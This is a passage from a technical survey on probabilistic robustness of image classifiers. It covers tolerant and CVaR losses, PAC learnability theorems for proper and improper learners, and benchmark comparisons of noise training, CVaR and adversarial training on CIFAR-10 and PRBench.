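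The repair does not help here. The ball around 0.8 overlaps the region with label 1 from 1.2 to 1.8, so the point at 0.8 has a failure probability of 0.3 whichever label the classifier gives the point itself. For ρ up to 0.3, the point already has the full loss of 1, so mislabelling it adds no further loss under the repair.

The remedy is the domination condition: any region inside the ε-ball of a data point that has positive weight under the data distribution must also have positive weight under that point's measure. The equal mixture of the uniform measure and the local data distribution, which Bungert and colleagues propose, meets this condition. In the ball around 0, the point 0.8 holds a third of the data, so the mixture gives it a weight of 1/6. Giving label 1 to that point then raises the failure probability at 0 from zero to 1/6, and the two choices of label no longer tie:

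| Risk, for ρ up to 0.15 | Label 0 at the point 0.8 | Label 1 at the point 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform measure, original ramp | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Uniform measure, repaired ramp | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Mixture, either ramp | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Worst case | 1/5 | 3/5 |

If the data have a density, the uniform measure on a Euclidean ball meets the condition. For a finite data set, it always fails the condition, even if no two points are close together, because each point lies in its own ball and has zero mass under the uniform measure. For an isolated data point, the mixture puts half of its mass on the point itself. With the mixture, even the original loss penalizes misclassifying the centre of a ball, as long as ρ is below 1/2.

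### What happens in trained networks

Bungert and colleagues tested the repair on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with uniform noise on l_infinity balls. For each training image, their algorithm draws 20 perturbations, estimates CVaR from them, and follows the gradient of either that estimate or the loss on the clean image, whichever is larger. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over three runs, with the original loss first and the repaired loss second. "99% of noise" is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under 99% of random perturbations.

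| ρ in training | Clean | Random noise | 99% of noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.7 / 80.7 | 79.2 / 78.1 | 70.0 / 68.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 88.3 / 88.2 | 85.6 / 86.0 | 78.3 / 78.8 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 90.0 / 90.4 | 88.6 / 88.7 | 80.9 / 80.9 | 7.2 / 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 90.7 / 91.5 | 88.9 / 88.9 | 81.6 / 81.2 | 2.0 / 1.9 |

The repair makes little difference. It lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point at ρ = 0.01 and raises it by up to 0.8 points at larger tolerances. The largest gains are against PGD, at ρ = 0.3 here and at ρ = 0.1 on MNIST (14.2% instead of 8.9%), but the results come from only three runs and the paper doesn't report their spread.

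The last column also conflicts with the limit theorem, which suggests that smaller tolerances should bring the network closer to adversarial training. At ρ = 0.01, the network classifies almost no attacked images correctly. Bungert and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR is hard to compute with the algorithms at very small tolerances, where 20 draws usually miss the worst perturbations.

The paper tests whether misclassified centres occur in practice by drawing 100 random perturbations of every CIFAR-10 image that a trained network got wrong. For the vast majority of these images, the network also got all 100 perturbed copies wrong, but for some it classified a large share correctly, in a few cases nearly all. The network trained with the original loss at ρ = 0.01 misclassifies about 18% of test images, so the images with many correct copies are a small part of that 18%. The paper shows them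 in histograms and gives no overall rate.

Networks trained with the repaired loss also had such images, and the experiments gave no strong evidence that they had fewer. The theorem behind the repair covers only inputs whose perturbed copies are classified correctly with probability one. A minimizer cannot mislabel these inputs, except on a set of zero weight. The proof relabels the mislabelled inputs, which lowers the standard risk and changes no failure probability. For a finite data set and the uniform measure, the same step rules out more errors, because relabelling one data point does not affect any other. If no input appears with both labels, a minimizer under the hard threshold misclassifies no data point whose failure probability is ρ or less.

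Bungert and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and practice to estimating CVaR from samples. That is probably only part of the reason, because the algorithm computes the loss on the clean image exactly. The theorem also assumes a classifier that can change its label at a single point, and a network with continuous scores cannot do this without changing the labels nearby. In addition, training does not reach the minimum over all classifiers, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover test images outside the training set.

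## How the set and the measure together decide what can be learned

A learner cannot minimize these risks directly because it has only a sample of labelled inputs, not the data distribution. It usually searches a restricted class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Empirical risk minimization, a proper learner, chooses the member of H with the lowest average loss on the sample. H is learnable under a given loss if some sample size guarantees, for every data distribution, that the learned classifier's risk is within α of the lowest in H with probability at least 1 − β. For the standard loss, empirical risk minimization learns H whenever the VC dimension of H is finite.

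Under a given zero-one loss, each classifier in H turns a list of labelled inputs into a pattern of zeros and ones. The VC dimension of the loss class is the length of the longest list on which H produces every such pattern. If this dimension is finite, empirical risk minimization works with a sample size proportional to it. For the standard loss, it equals the VC dimension of H, but for a robust loss it can be far larger.

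### Single error points and the worst case

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed how large the gap can be between the VC dimension of a class and that of its worst-case losses. They take m inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap, all with the correct label +1, and build one classifier for every string of m bits. Each classifier labels everything +1, except for one point in the ball of each input whose bit is 1. No two classifiers mislabel the same point. This class has a VC dimension of at most 1, yet its worst-case losses on the m inputs include every possible pattern of 0s and 1s.

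From such classes they build one with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn in the worst case. More data does not help, even if some member of the class has a worst-case risk of zero. They also prove that every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner, although its sample size is sometimes exponential in that dimension.

Under the uniform measure, a single error point has probability zero, so every classifier in the m-input class has a tolerant loss of 0 at all m inputs, and the difficulty disappears. But Raman and colleagues found that the difficulty returns when the error regions are larger.

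### Error regions that tip the balance

Their construction is easiest to follow with two inputs, c₁ and c₂, and a tolerance of ρ = 0.05. Both inputs have the correct label +1, and their balls do not overlap. The balls contain the following separate regions, none of which includes c₁ or c₂:

- a shared region in each ball, with probability exactly 0.05 under the uniform measure;
- small regions named 10 and 11 in the ball around c₁, each with probability 0.01;
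- small regions named 01 and 11 in the ball around c₂, each with probability 0.01.

The class has four classifiers, h₀₀, h₁₀, h₀₁ and h₁₁. Each gives the label −1 to both shared regions and to any small region named after it, and +1 to everything else.

| Classifier | Failure probability at c₁ | Failure probability at c₂ | Tolerant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0, 0 |
| h₁₀ | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1, 0 |
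| h₀₁ | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0, 1 |
| h₁₁ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1, 1 |

The shared regions use up the whole tolerance, so even a tiny extra region changes the loss from 0 to 1. All four patterns appear, so the loss class has VC dimension at least 2.

The class has a VC dimension of only 1. To reach 2, it would need two points that its classifiers label in all four ways. Neither point could lie in a shared region, where every classifier outputs −1, or outside all the regions, where every classifier outputs +1. If both points lie in small regions with the same name, every classifier gives them the same label. If the names differ, no classifier labels both points −1.

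With m inputs, each ball has a shared region of probability ρ and 2^(m−1) small regions, one for every string of m bits with a 1 in that ball's position. Raman and colleagues give each small region a positive probability of at most (1 − ρ)/2^m. Together, the shared and small regions fill at most (1 + ρ)/2 of the ball, so they fit at any tolerance below 1.

### From the gap to a failure of every proper learner

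A large loss class does not by itself rule out proper learning. In the two-input class, a learner could choose h₀₀, which has no tolerant loss at either input. The proof therefore removes the classifiers that do well everywhere.

Suppose there are three inputs, c₁, c₂ and c₃, and only three classifiers, each failing at exactly one input, a different one for each. The data distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of two inputs and none on the third. The classifier that fails at the unused input has a tolerant risk of zero. If the learner sees only one example, c₁, it can rule out the classifier that fails there, but it cannot tell whether c₂ or c₃ is the unused input. A wrong guess gives a risk of 1/2, so the risk averages 1/4 over the two possibilities.

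The general version has 3m inputs and classifiers that each fail at exactly m of them. Each distribution puts its data on 2m of the inputs, and the learner gets a sample of m examples. For any proper learner, the average risk over all such distributions is again at least 1/4, so the expected risk is at least 1/4 on at least one of them. Since risk cannot exceed 1, the learner's risk on that distribution is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

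Raman and colleagues then combine these classes for all values of m, using new inputs for each. They add error regions so that a classifier built for one group of inputs fails at every input of the other groups. The combined class still has a VC dimension of at most 1. For any number of examples n, the data can come from the group with m = n, so no sample size is enough.

Their Theorem 3.1 covers the case where the perturbation set is an l_p ball and the measure is uniform. For every tolerance ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the ρ-tolerant loss.

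The proof works only if the learner must choose a classifier from the class. The classifier that always answers +1 has zero risk on all of these hard distributions, but it is not in the class. *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022), an earlier version of this work, listed improper learning under the tolerant loss as an open question.

### The same ball under other measures

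Changing the measure can make the same classes learnable even if the ball stays the same. If the measure puts all its weight on the zero perturbation, the tolerant loss equals the standard loss for every ρ below 1, so finite VC dimension is enough for proper learning.

Finite VC dimension is also enough if the measure puts its weight on K perturbations, however they are spread over the ball. Raman and colleagues prove this for perturbation sets with K members, and the proof carries over because the tolerant loss ignores perturbations of zero weight. It works by counting:

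1. Replace a list of n inputs with all their perturbed copies, of which there are at most nK.
2. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class of finite VC dimension can label these copies in at most about (nK)^VC ways, where VC is the dimension of H.
3. The labels of the copies determine the n losses, so there are at most that many loss patterns.
4. To produce all 2^n patterns, the class would need 2^n ≤ (nK)^VC, which fails once n is larger than a multiple of VC · ln K.

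The loss class therefore has a VC dimension of O(VC · ln K), and empirical risk minimization needs O((VC · ln K + ln(1/β))/α²) examples. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) proves nearly the same bound for the worst-case loss on sets of K points, with VC · log(VC · K) in place of VC · ln K.

| Measure on the same l_p ball | What finite VC dimension guarantees under the tolerant loss |
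|---|---|
| All weight on zero | proper learning, as for the standard loss |
| Weight on K perturbations | proper learning, with a sample size that grows like VC · ln K |
| Uniform | nothing for proper learners: some classes of VC dimension 1 defeat them all |

Stored pictures belong in the middle row. A CIFAR-10 picture has roughly 10^3,780 whole-step copies, so ln K is about 8,700. The impossibility theorem needs infinitely many possible inputs, so it does not apply to these pictures. This helps little in practice, because the bound on the sample size is still thousands of times larger than for the standard loss. For a class of VC dimension 1, the bound on the loss class is also close to the true value. The construction with m inputs needs about 2^(m−1) separate regions in each ball, and the ball around a CIFAR-10 picture has room for m up to about 12,500.

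### Losses without a jump

The uniform measure causes this trouble only in combination with the tolerant loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 at F = ρ. Suppose instead that the loss is a function of the failure probability F whose slope never exceeds L. Raman and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 4.2, that empirical risk minimization then learns every class of finite VC dimension, for every perturbation set and every measure. The sample size is

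n = O((VC · L² · ln(L/α) + ln(1/β))/α²).

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random noise. Give each of n inputs a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the classifier in H whose labels correlate best with the signs. If even the best correlation is small on average, the sample gives a reliable estimate of every classifier's risk at once. The argument has three steps:

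1. Passing from F to a loss with slope at most L multiplies the complexity by at most L.
2. F is an average over perturbation functions g. The best correlation that a single classifier can achieve on average over g is no higher than the average of the best correlations for each g separately.
3. For any one g, the perturbed inputs g(x₁), …, g(x_n) are simply n inputs, and a class of finite VC dimension has low complexity on any n inputs.

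The last step removes the set and the measure from the bound, because the VC dimension limits how H can label the distorted inputs, regardless of g.

The two-input class shows why the slope matters. Its classifiers' failure probabilities differ by 0.01, so a loss with slope at most L differs by at most 0.01 · L between them. This difference shrinks as the small regions shrink, so choosing the wrong classifier matters less. Under the tolerant loss, the difference stays at 1 even as the regions shrink.

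The theorem covers the average-case loss, with L = 1, and the ramp, with L = 1/ρ. For the ramp, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/ρ². At ρ = 0.01 it is more than 10,000 times the bound for the average-case loss, and as ρ goes to zero it grows without limit and no longer guarantees anything. The tilted loss at t = 10 has a slope of about 2,200 at F = 0, so the factor L² is nearly five million.

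The L^q norm, F^(1/q), has infinite slope at F = 0 when q is above 1, so the theorem does not apply directly. But the function is continuous, and replacing its steepest part with a line of slope about α^(1−q) changes the loss by at most α. Learning is therefore possible in principle, and only a jump in the loss would make it impossible. For q = 10 and α = 0.1, however, the slope L is 10⁹, which makes the bound useless in practice.

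A bounded slope is not necessary for learnability either. A loss that depends only on whether the unperturbed input is classified correctly has a jump, but it is learnable whenever the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension.

### A measure that hides an infinite class

Finite VC dimension is not always necessary. In Theorem 4.3, the inputs are real numbers and the classifiers are x ↦ sign(sin(ωx)), one for every real ω. This class has infinite VC dimension because a rapidly oscillating sine wave can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. The perturbation functions multiply x by a number c drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

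Since the sine is an odd function, c and −c lead to opposite labels. If neither x nor ω is zero, the perturbed input gets each label half the time, so F = 1/2 whatever the correct label is. At x = 0 every classifier gives the same label, so all nonzero values of ω have the same risk. If ω = 0, the classifier always outputs +1. The learner therefore has only two options to compare, ω = 0 and ω ≠ 0, and a small sample is enough.

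Raman and colleagues conclude that a careful choice of set and measure can smooth out the complexity of a class, just as finite VC dimension can make up for a complicated set and measure. But their example is rather weak evidence that smoothing is useful, because it makes the class learnable by reducing every classifier but one to a coin flip. The perturbations are also not small, since they can turn x into −x. The measure is not essential here either, because with the same set, every ω other than zero has a worst-case loss of 1 at every x other than zero, so the class is just as easy to learn in the worst case.

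### Competing against a stricter requirement

Proper learning becomes possible again if we ask for less. Instead of matching the best ρ-tolerant risk in the class, the learner may aim for the best risk at a stricter tolerance ρ* < ρ. Theorem 5.2 of Raman and colleagues guarantees this for every class of finite VC dimension, every set and every measure. The learner minimizes the ρ*-tolerant loss on a sample of size

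n = O((VC/(ρ − ρ*)² · ln(1/((ρ − ρ*)α)) + ln(1/β))/α²).

The proof places a sloping loss between the two tolerant losses, though the learner never has to compute it. This loss is 0 up to F = ρ*, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from F = ρ onwards. Its slope is at most 1/(ρ − ρ*), so a large enough sample estimates its mean well for all classifiers at once. The chosen classifier has a low ρ*-tolerant loss on the sample, and its sloping loss there is no higher. Its true mean sloping loss is therefore also low, and its true ρ-tolerant risk is no higher than that.

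In the two-input class, a tolerance of ρ* = 0.04 makes all four classifiers fail at both inputs, so the best risk at ρ* is 1 and the guarantee is empty. In such hard cases, the theorem compares the learner with a much weaker standard. The theorem is informative when H contains a classifier that meets the tolerance by a margin.

The strictest comparison is with the lowest worst-case risk in H. Theorem 5.3 shows that a learner that minimizes the worst-case loss on the sample has ρ-tolerant risk within α of it. The sample size is O((VC/ρ² · ln(1/(ρα)) + ln(1/β))/α²), which is linear in the VC dimension. This gives some theoretical support for using adversarial training to gain robustness to random noise, as long as H contains a classifier with low worst-case risk. The theorem assumes exact minimization, which a gradient search such as PGD only approximates.

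The learner does not need to know the measure, and Raman and colleagues call the guarantee measure-independent. But the order of the quantifiers matters. Their proof fixes μ before the sample arrives:

for every μ, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample, the ρ-tolerant risk under μ is low.

The theorem protects against a noise source that is unknown but fixed, not against someone who picks the noise after studying the classifier. It does not guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample, the risk is low under every μ at once. Consider a variant of the class with single error points in which all the error points of each classifier lie at the same offset from their inputs, and each classifier has a different offset. Someone who sees the trained classifier can then choose the measure that puts all its weight on that classifier's offset. Under this measure, the tolerant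 risk equals the worst-case risk. By the argument with 3m inputs, that risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although another classifier in the class has zero worst-case risk. For a finite list of measures, the 2022 version by Raman and colleagues has a guarantee that covers all of them at once, with a sample size that grows with the square of the list's length.

### Why Robey and colleagues found an advantage

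Theorem 3.1 may seem to contradict Proposition 4.2 of the paper that introduced the tolerant loss. There, Robey and colleagues prove that for every threshold ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class whose sample complexity is proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀) at tolerance ρ = 0 but constant, as for the standard loss, when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀.

They also start from the construction of Montasser and colleagues, but replace the single error points with small regions and use no shared region. They set m to log₂(1/ρ₀), rounded up, plus one, and give each region a probability of at most ρ₀/m. For ρ₀ = 0.01, there are m = 8 inputs, 256 classifiers and 128 regions in each ball, each with a probability of at most 0.00125. At ρ = 0, every region counts, and the loss class has a VC dimension of at least 8. At ρ = 0.01, no classifier's errors near any input add up to more than the tolerance.

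The two results are compatible because each concerns a specially constructed class. For any tolerance, Robey and colleagues can make the error regions so small that they fall within it, and Raman and colleagues can add a shared region so that the same small regions determine whether the error exceeds the tolerance. Neither construction shows which case is typical.

Both results are also less dramatic than they sound. In the class that Robey and colleagues build, all classifiers have the same tolerant loss at every labelled input once ρ lies between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, so there is nothing to learn. The advantage also grows slowly as ρ₀ shrinks, and m is only 21 even for ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶. The two-input class is difficult only when 0.05 ≤ ρ < 0.06, because all four classifiers pass at both inputs at 0.06 and all four fail below 0.05. With 20 inputs, the corresponding range is less than a millionth wide,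 so a slight change in ρ removes the difficulty from that class.

Linear classifiers do not have this problem. On the l_2 ball with the uniform measure, their tolerant loss is the worst-case loss at the smaller radius v_ρ. If the weight vector w has length 1, the loss is 1 exactly when y(w · x + b) < v_ρ. This condition is linear in the vector yx and the label y, so the loss class has VC dimension at most d + 2. The hard classes consist of classifiers whose errors lie in scattered regions, and none of these theorems shows that ordinary neural networks behave the same way.

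### Tolerance in the radius

A separate line of work keeps the worst-case loss and relaxes the radius instead. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) compare the learner's worst-case risk at radius r with the best worst-case risk in H at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. They do this because the exact radius is usually somewhat arbitrary, so there is little point in matching the best risk at exactly r. Their "tolerance" γ is a margin in the radius and is unrelated to ρ.

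No measure appears in this definition, but one appears in the algorithm. The learner perturbs the training inputs at random, trains an ordinary classifier h on them, and answers each query by a majority vote of h over a small ball around the query. In Euclidean space, the argument can run as follows:

1. Suppose that the vote is wrong at some point z within r of the input x.
2. Then h is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius γr around z.
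3. That small ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and has a fraction (1 + 1/γ)^(−d) of its volume.
4. So h has a failure probability of at least ½(1 + 1/γ)^(−d) under the uniform measure on the larger ball.

If h fails less often than this, the vote is right everywhere within r of x. A low enough average-case risk for h therefore gives a worst-case guarantee for the vote, though not for h itself. The sample size, O(VC · (1 + 1/γ)^O(d)/α), grows with the volume ratio. With γ = 0.1, this ratio is 121 in two dimensions and about 10^3,199 in 3,072 dimensions. The result also requires some classifier in H to have zero worst-case risk at the larger radius.

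Ashtiani and colleagues give a more complicated algorithm that replaces the volume ratio with roughly its logarithm. It needs about d · VC · log(1 + 1/γ)/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and works even when no classifier has zero risk. For the same d and γ, the factor d · ln(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simpler method with a similar sample size. The method minimizes the worst-case loss at radius (1 + γ)r on the sample, then takes a majority vote over balls of radius γr. The proof uses a finite net, a set of points in the larger ball. Every classifier in H that errs on at least a fraction η of that ball also errs on some point in the net. VC theory guarantees a net with O(VC/η) points. The worst-case loss over the net is easy to learn because the sample size grows only logarithmically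 with the number of points. With η equal to half the inverse volume ratio, the logarithm of the number of points is about d · log(1 + 1/γ).

The same net would improve Theorem 5.3. With a net for η = ρ under the measure μ, a classifier with F > ρ at an input makes a mistake on the net, and any mistake on the net is also a worst-case mistake. The loss over the net therefore lies between the tolerant and worst-case losses, and the factor VC/ρ² in the sample size becomes about VC · log(VC/ρ). For VC = 100, ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants, the sample size drops from 10⁸ or more to the order of 10⁵.

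Relaxing the radius does less for proper learners than relaxing ρ. Theorem 7 of Ashtiani and colleagues shows that, with Euclidean balls as the perturbation sets, there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn even with a margin in the radius. The single-point construction suggests that this is because enlarging the balls changes nothing when the inputs are far enough apart. Each classifier still has the same few error points, and the learner still cannot tell which inputs are unused. The majority vote removes isolated error points, but the resulting classifier may lie outside the class.

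Proper learning does work if errors are never isolated. In Theorem 5.4, Raman and colleagues assume that every perturbation in the smaller set belongs to a small ball of perturbations, inside the larger set, for which the classifier gives the same label. Checking a finite cover of the set then finds every relevant error, and minimizing the worst-case loss over the larger set is enough. They show that linear classifiers with l_p balls meet this condition.

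### What replaces the VC dimension

Finite VC dimension is not sufficient for proper robust learning, and the sine example shows that it is not necessary either, so we would like a different quantity that determines whether a class is learnable. For the worst case, with improper learners allowed, finite VC dimension is sufficient but still not necessary. For example, if the perturbation set is the whole input space, every classifier that uses both labels has a worst-case loss of 1 everywhere, and any class is trivially learnable.

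Ashtiani and colleagues report that a dimension Montasser and coauthors introduced in 2022 characterizes worst-case learnability exactly. Its definition uses a graph that can have infinitely many vertices and edges, which makes it hard to compute for a given class, and they write that a simpler characterization "remains elusive". Raman and colleagues leave a combinatorial characterization of proper learning under the ρ-tolerant loss to future work. Such a characterization would have to depend on the measure as well as the set, because a measure on finitely many points of an l_p ball makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable, but the uniform measure on the same ball does not.

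## Training and testing under a chosen measure

The learning guarantees assume that the learner minimizes the loss exactly, which nobody can do for a neural network. In practice, people draw perturbations from the measure, use cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss, and train the network by gradient descent.

### Noise training

The simplest method of this kind minimizes the average-case risk. Wang and colleagues, in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, call it corruption training. Each update has four steps:

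1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Draw one perturbation from the measure for each image and add it.
3. Compute the average cross-entropy over the perturbed copies.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this average.

The loss on one random draw is a poor estimate of an image's average loss, but its error is zero on average, so the gradient is also right on average. Over thousands of images, the errors largely cancel. Wang and colleagues add that a few fragile images usually account for most of the average loss, so large relative errors on the other images have little effect on it. Noise training with one draw per image takes no more computation than ordinary training.

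The comparison with adversarial training used CIFAR-10, a wide residual network, and uniform noise on l_infinity balls of two sizes. The table gives accuracy on all test images, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Clean | Noise, radius 8/255 | Noise, radius about 25/255 | PGD attack, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Noise, 8/255 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 0.2 |
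| Noise, 25/255 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 40.1 |

At each noise level, the network trained on noise of the same strength did best, about four points ahead of the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also took about six times as long. But when both were trained at the small radius, the adversarially trained network did much better on strong noise than the noise-trained one (86.1% against 76.0%). This is plausible in high dimensions, where a typical linear classifier that withstands every perturbation of a given length also withstands most random perturbations that are tens of times longer.

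The network trained on strong noise is more accurate on images with that noise than on clean images. This happens because nearly all uniform perturbations in 3,072 dimensions have about the same Euclidean length, so the training data contained almost nothing close to a clean image.

Adversarial robustness also carried over from training images to test images less well than accuracy under noise did. The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 67.3% of training images but only 40.1% of test images, while the gap between training and test accuracy under noise never exceeded 9 points. Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, in which their upper bound on the gap for noise grows with the logarithm of the widest layer's width, while a known lower bound on the complexity of the worst-case loss class grows with the square root of the input dimension. They acknowledge that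 this lower bound does not prove that the worst-case gap itself must be large.

The loss can also give some mistakes more weight than others. In an experiment on MNIST, Wang and colleagues multiplied the cross-entropy by 100 for images of the digit 8. With ordinary training, the network soon overfitted. A network trained with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3) had a lower test loss on noisy images than the ordinary network had on clean ones.

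### The CVaR algorithm

Noise training weights all draws equally. Robey and colleagues instead train on CVaR, the average loss over the worst ρ fraction of perturbations. Their algorithm keeps a threshold α for each image in the batch and works as follows:

1. Draw M perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Find the share of these losses that are at least α, and replace α with α − η(1 − share/ρ), where η is a step size.
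3. Repeat the first two steps T times.
4. Change the weights to lower the average excess loss, (L − α)₊/ρ, over the draws and the batch.

The threshold α rises when more than a fraction ρ of the losses reach it and falls when fewer do, so it settles near the value at risk. The weight update then uses only the draws whose losses reach α. Finding α is a convex problem for any network, whereas finding the most harmful perturbation in adversarial training is not.

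The algorithm has trouble setting the threshold α when ρ is small. Robey and colleagues use M = 20 and η = 1. With ρ = 0.05, α stays the same when exactly one of the 20 losses reaches it. With ρ = 0.01, α changes at every step, rising by 4 if one loss reaches it and falling by 1 if none does. These jumps are large for cross-entropy, which is usually close to zero on correct predictions.

Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, and were surprised that larger values tended to make more images robust to most perturbations. They suspect that training is unstable at small values. The update rule also implies that at values of 1 or more, the algorithm eventually trains on the mean loss, not on the worst losses as the name CVaR suggests. Above 1, ρ is no longer a fraction, and α falls at every update. Once α is below all the sampled losses, the weight update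 follows the gradient of the mean loss, divided by ρ, which amounts to noise training with 20 draws per image and a smaller step size. So the ρ used in training need not match the tolerance used in testing, and a good result at a tolerance of 1% does not show that training concentrated on the worst 1%.

They supported the method with CIFAR-10 results from 2022. They drew perturbations uniformly from the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 and used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. The column for 99% of noise gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly under at least 99 of 100 random perturbations.

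| Training | Clean | Random noise | 99% of noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR training kept nearly all of the ordinary network's clean accuracy and made 88.55% of images robust to 99% of the noise, compared with 82.32% for PGD adversarial training. Under attack, CVaR training had an accuracy of 0.71%, compared with 47.07% for PGD. Robey and colleagues report that CVaR training beat every baseline by more than six points at this 1% tolerance, but it beat the best baseline, another adversarial training method called DALE, by 5.65 points (88.55% to 82.90%).

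The noise training baseline is a bigger concern, since it did no better than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues had found that noise training raised accuracy by three points at the same noise level, so the comparison probably makes noise training look worse than it is.

### Adversarial training and noise robustness

In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) standardize such comparisons with PRBench, a benchmark of 222 models trained on seven image datasets with ten network architectures. The 13 training methods include ordinary training, six kinds of adversarial training, CVaR, and noise training with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise. The training radius is 8/255, except on MNIST, where it is 0.3. For each test image, they draw 100 perturbations at the training radius and at three larger radii, and run four attacks. The strongest attack, Auto-Attack,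 combines several search methods.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two noise columns count only the test images that the network classified correctly before any perturbation.

| Training | Clean | Auto-Attack | 99% of noise, 8/255 | Average in noise, radius 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 89.82 | 47.07 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 94.90 | 70.48 | 3 |
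| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.0 | 92.56 | 68.27 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 94.85 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 98.14 | 94.72 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 98.24 | 95.46 | 160 |

On these scores, adversarial training beats the methods designed for noise at both radii. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also provides robustness to noise, but that the reverse does not hold. They hypothesize, in what they call a bold claim, that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at noise. In an appendix, they add that they do not consider such methods obsolete and want others to test the hypothesis.

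CVaR does worse here than in the 2022 results. Its accuracy is lower than that of plain noise training in all three columns where either method scores above zero, and it takes twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had claimed it needed considerably less computation. The CVaR network classified 41.79% of images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack but none under two stronger attacks. Most likely, misleading gradients kept PGD from finding errors that were still there. The 2022 CVaR network had almost no resistance even to PGD, so the two groups probably used different training settings.

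Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed AT-PR, a hybrid method, because existing adversarial training aims at the worst case (*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, 2025). AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points (five in PRBench) to find different harmful perturbations of an image. From each one, it follows the gradient to the nearest decision boundary. It then trains on the perturbation furthest from the boundary, at the centre of the largest ball in which every perturbation causes an error. The idea is that removing the widest error region should lower the failure probability more than removing a narrow one.

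This explanation is doubtful because, in high dimension, even a cube with 90% of the perturbation set's radius holds almost none of the set's volume. A very wide ball of errors therefore adds practically nothing to the failure probability under the uniform measure. If AT-PR helps, it is probably because training on an error deep inside the wrong region moves the whole boundary further from the image, as other adversarial training does. The results fit this reading. KL-PGD, which looks for the perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities most, regardless of the error region's width, nearly matches AT-PR in both noise columns, has higher clean accuracy, and takes a sixth of the time.

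### Which images count

A network with 84% clean accuracy has fewer correct answers to lose than one with 94%. PRBench's noise scores leave out the images each network gets wrong without noise, so each network is scored on a different set of images, and the less accurate networks are probably scored on easier ones.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave misclassified images out of the average. They argue that a wrong prediction that survives perturbation is "robustly wrong", which is not a useful kind of robustness, and they call the inclusion of misclassified images in the code of Robey and colleagues a potential inconsistency. The objection would be sound if robustness meant that the prediction does not change, but both papers compare predictions with the true label, so an image that stays wrong already counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also quote an earlier paper's rule that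 the robustness of a misclassified sample should be 0. Following that rule would mean keeping the image in the average with a score of 0 rather than removing it.

The right denominator depends on the question. Someone who has already confirmed that a prediction is correct may want to know how likely it is to stay correct under noise, in which case the score should cover only correct predictions. Choosing between networks before deployment requires the share of all images that each network handles correctly.

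Multiplying a PRBench score by clean accuracy gives an approximate answer to the second question: the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly without noise and that also meet the noise criterion. At the 1% tolerance, the remaining images are the ones that the repaired loss of Bungert and colleagues counts as failed, because they violate at least one of these conditions. The score that Robey and colleagues use can be slightly higher, because it also accepts images that meet the noise criterion but are misclassified without noise. The table gives the products for uniform-noise training and PGD training with ResNet-18.

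| Dataset | 99% of noise, 8/255: noise training | 99% of noise, 8/255: PGD | Radius 0.12: noise training | Radius 0.12: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89 | 82 | 66 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 56 | 30 | 52 |
| CINIC-10 | 79 | 67 | 18 | 61 |
| SVHN | 94 | 88 | 93 | 88 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58 | 49 | 49 | 46 |
| ImageNet-50 | 77 | 63 | 70 | 59 |

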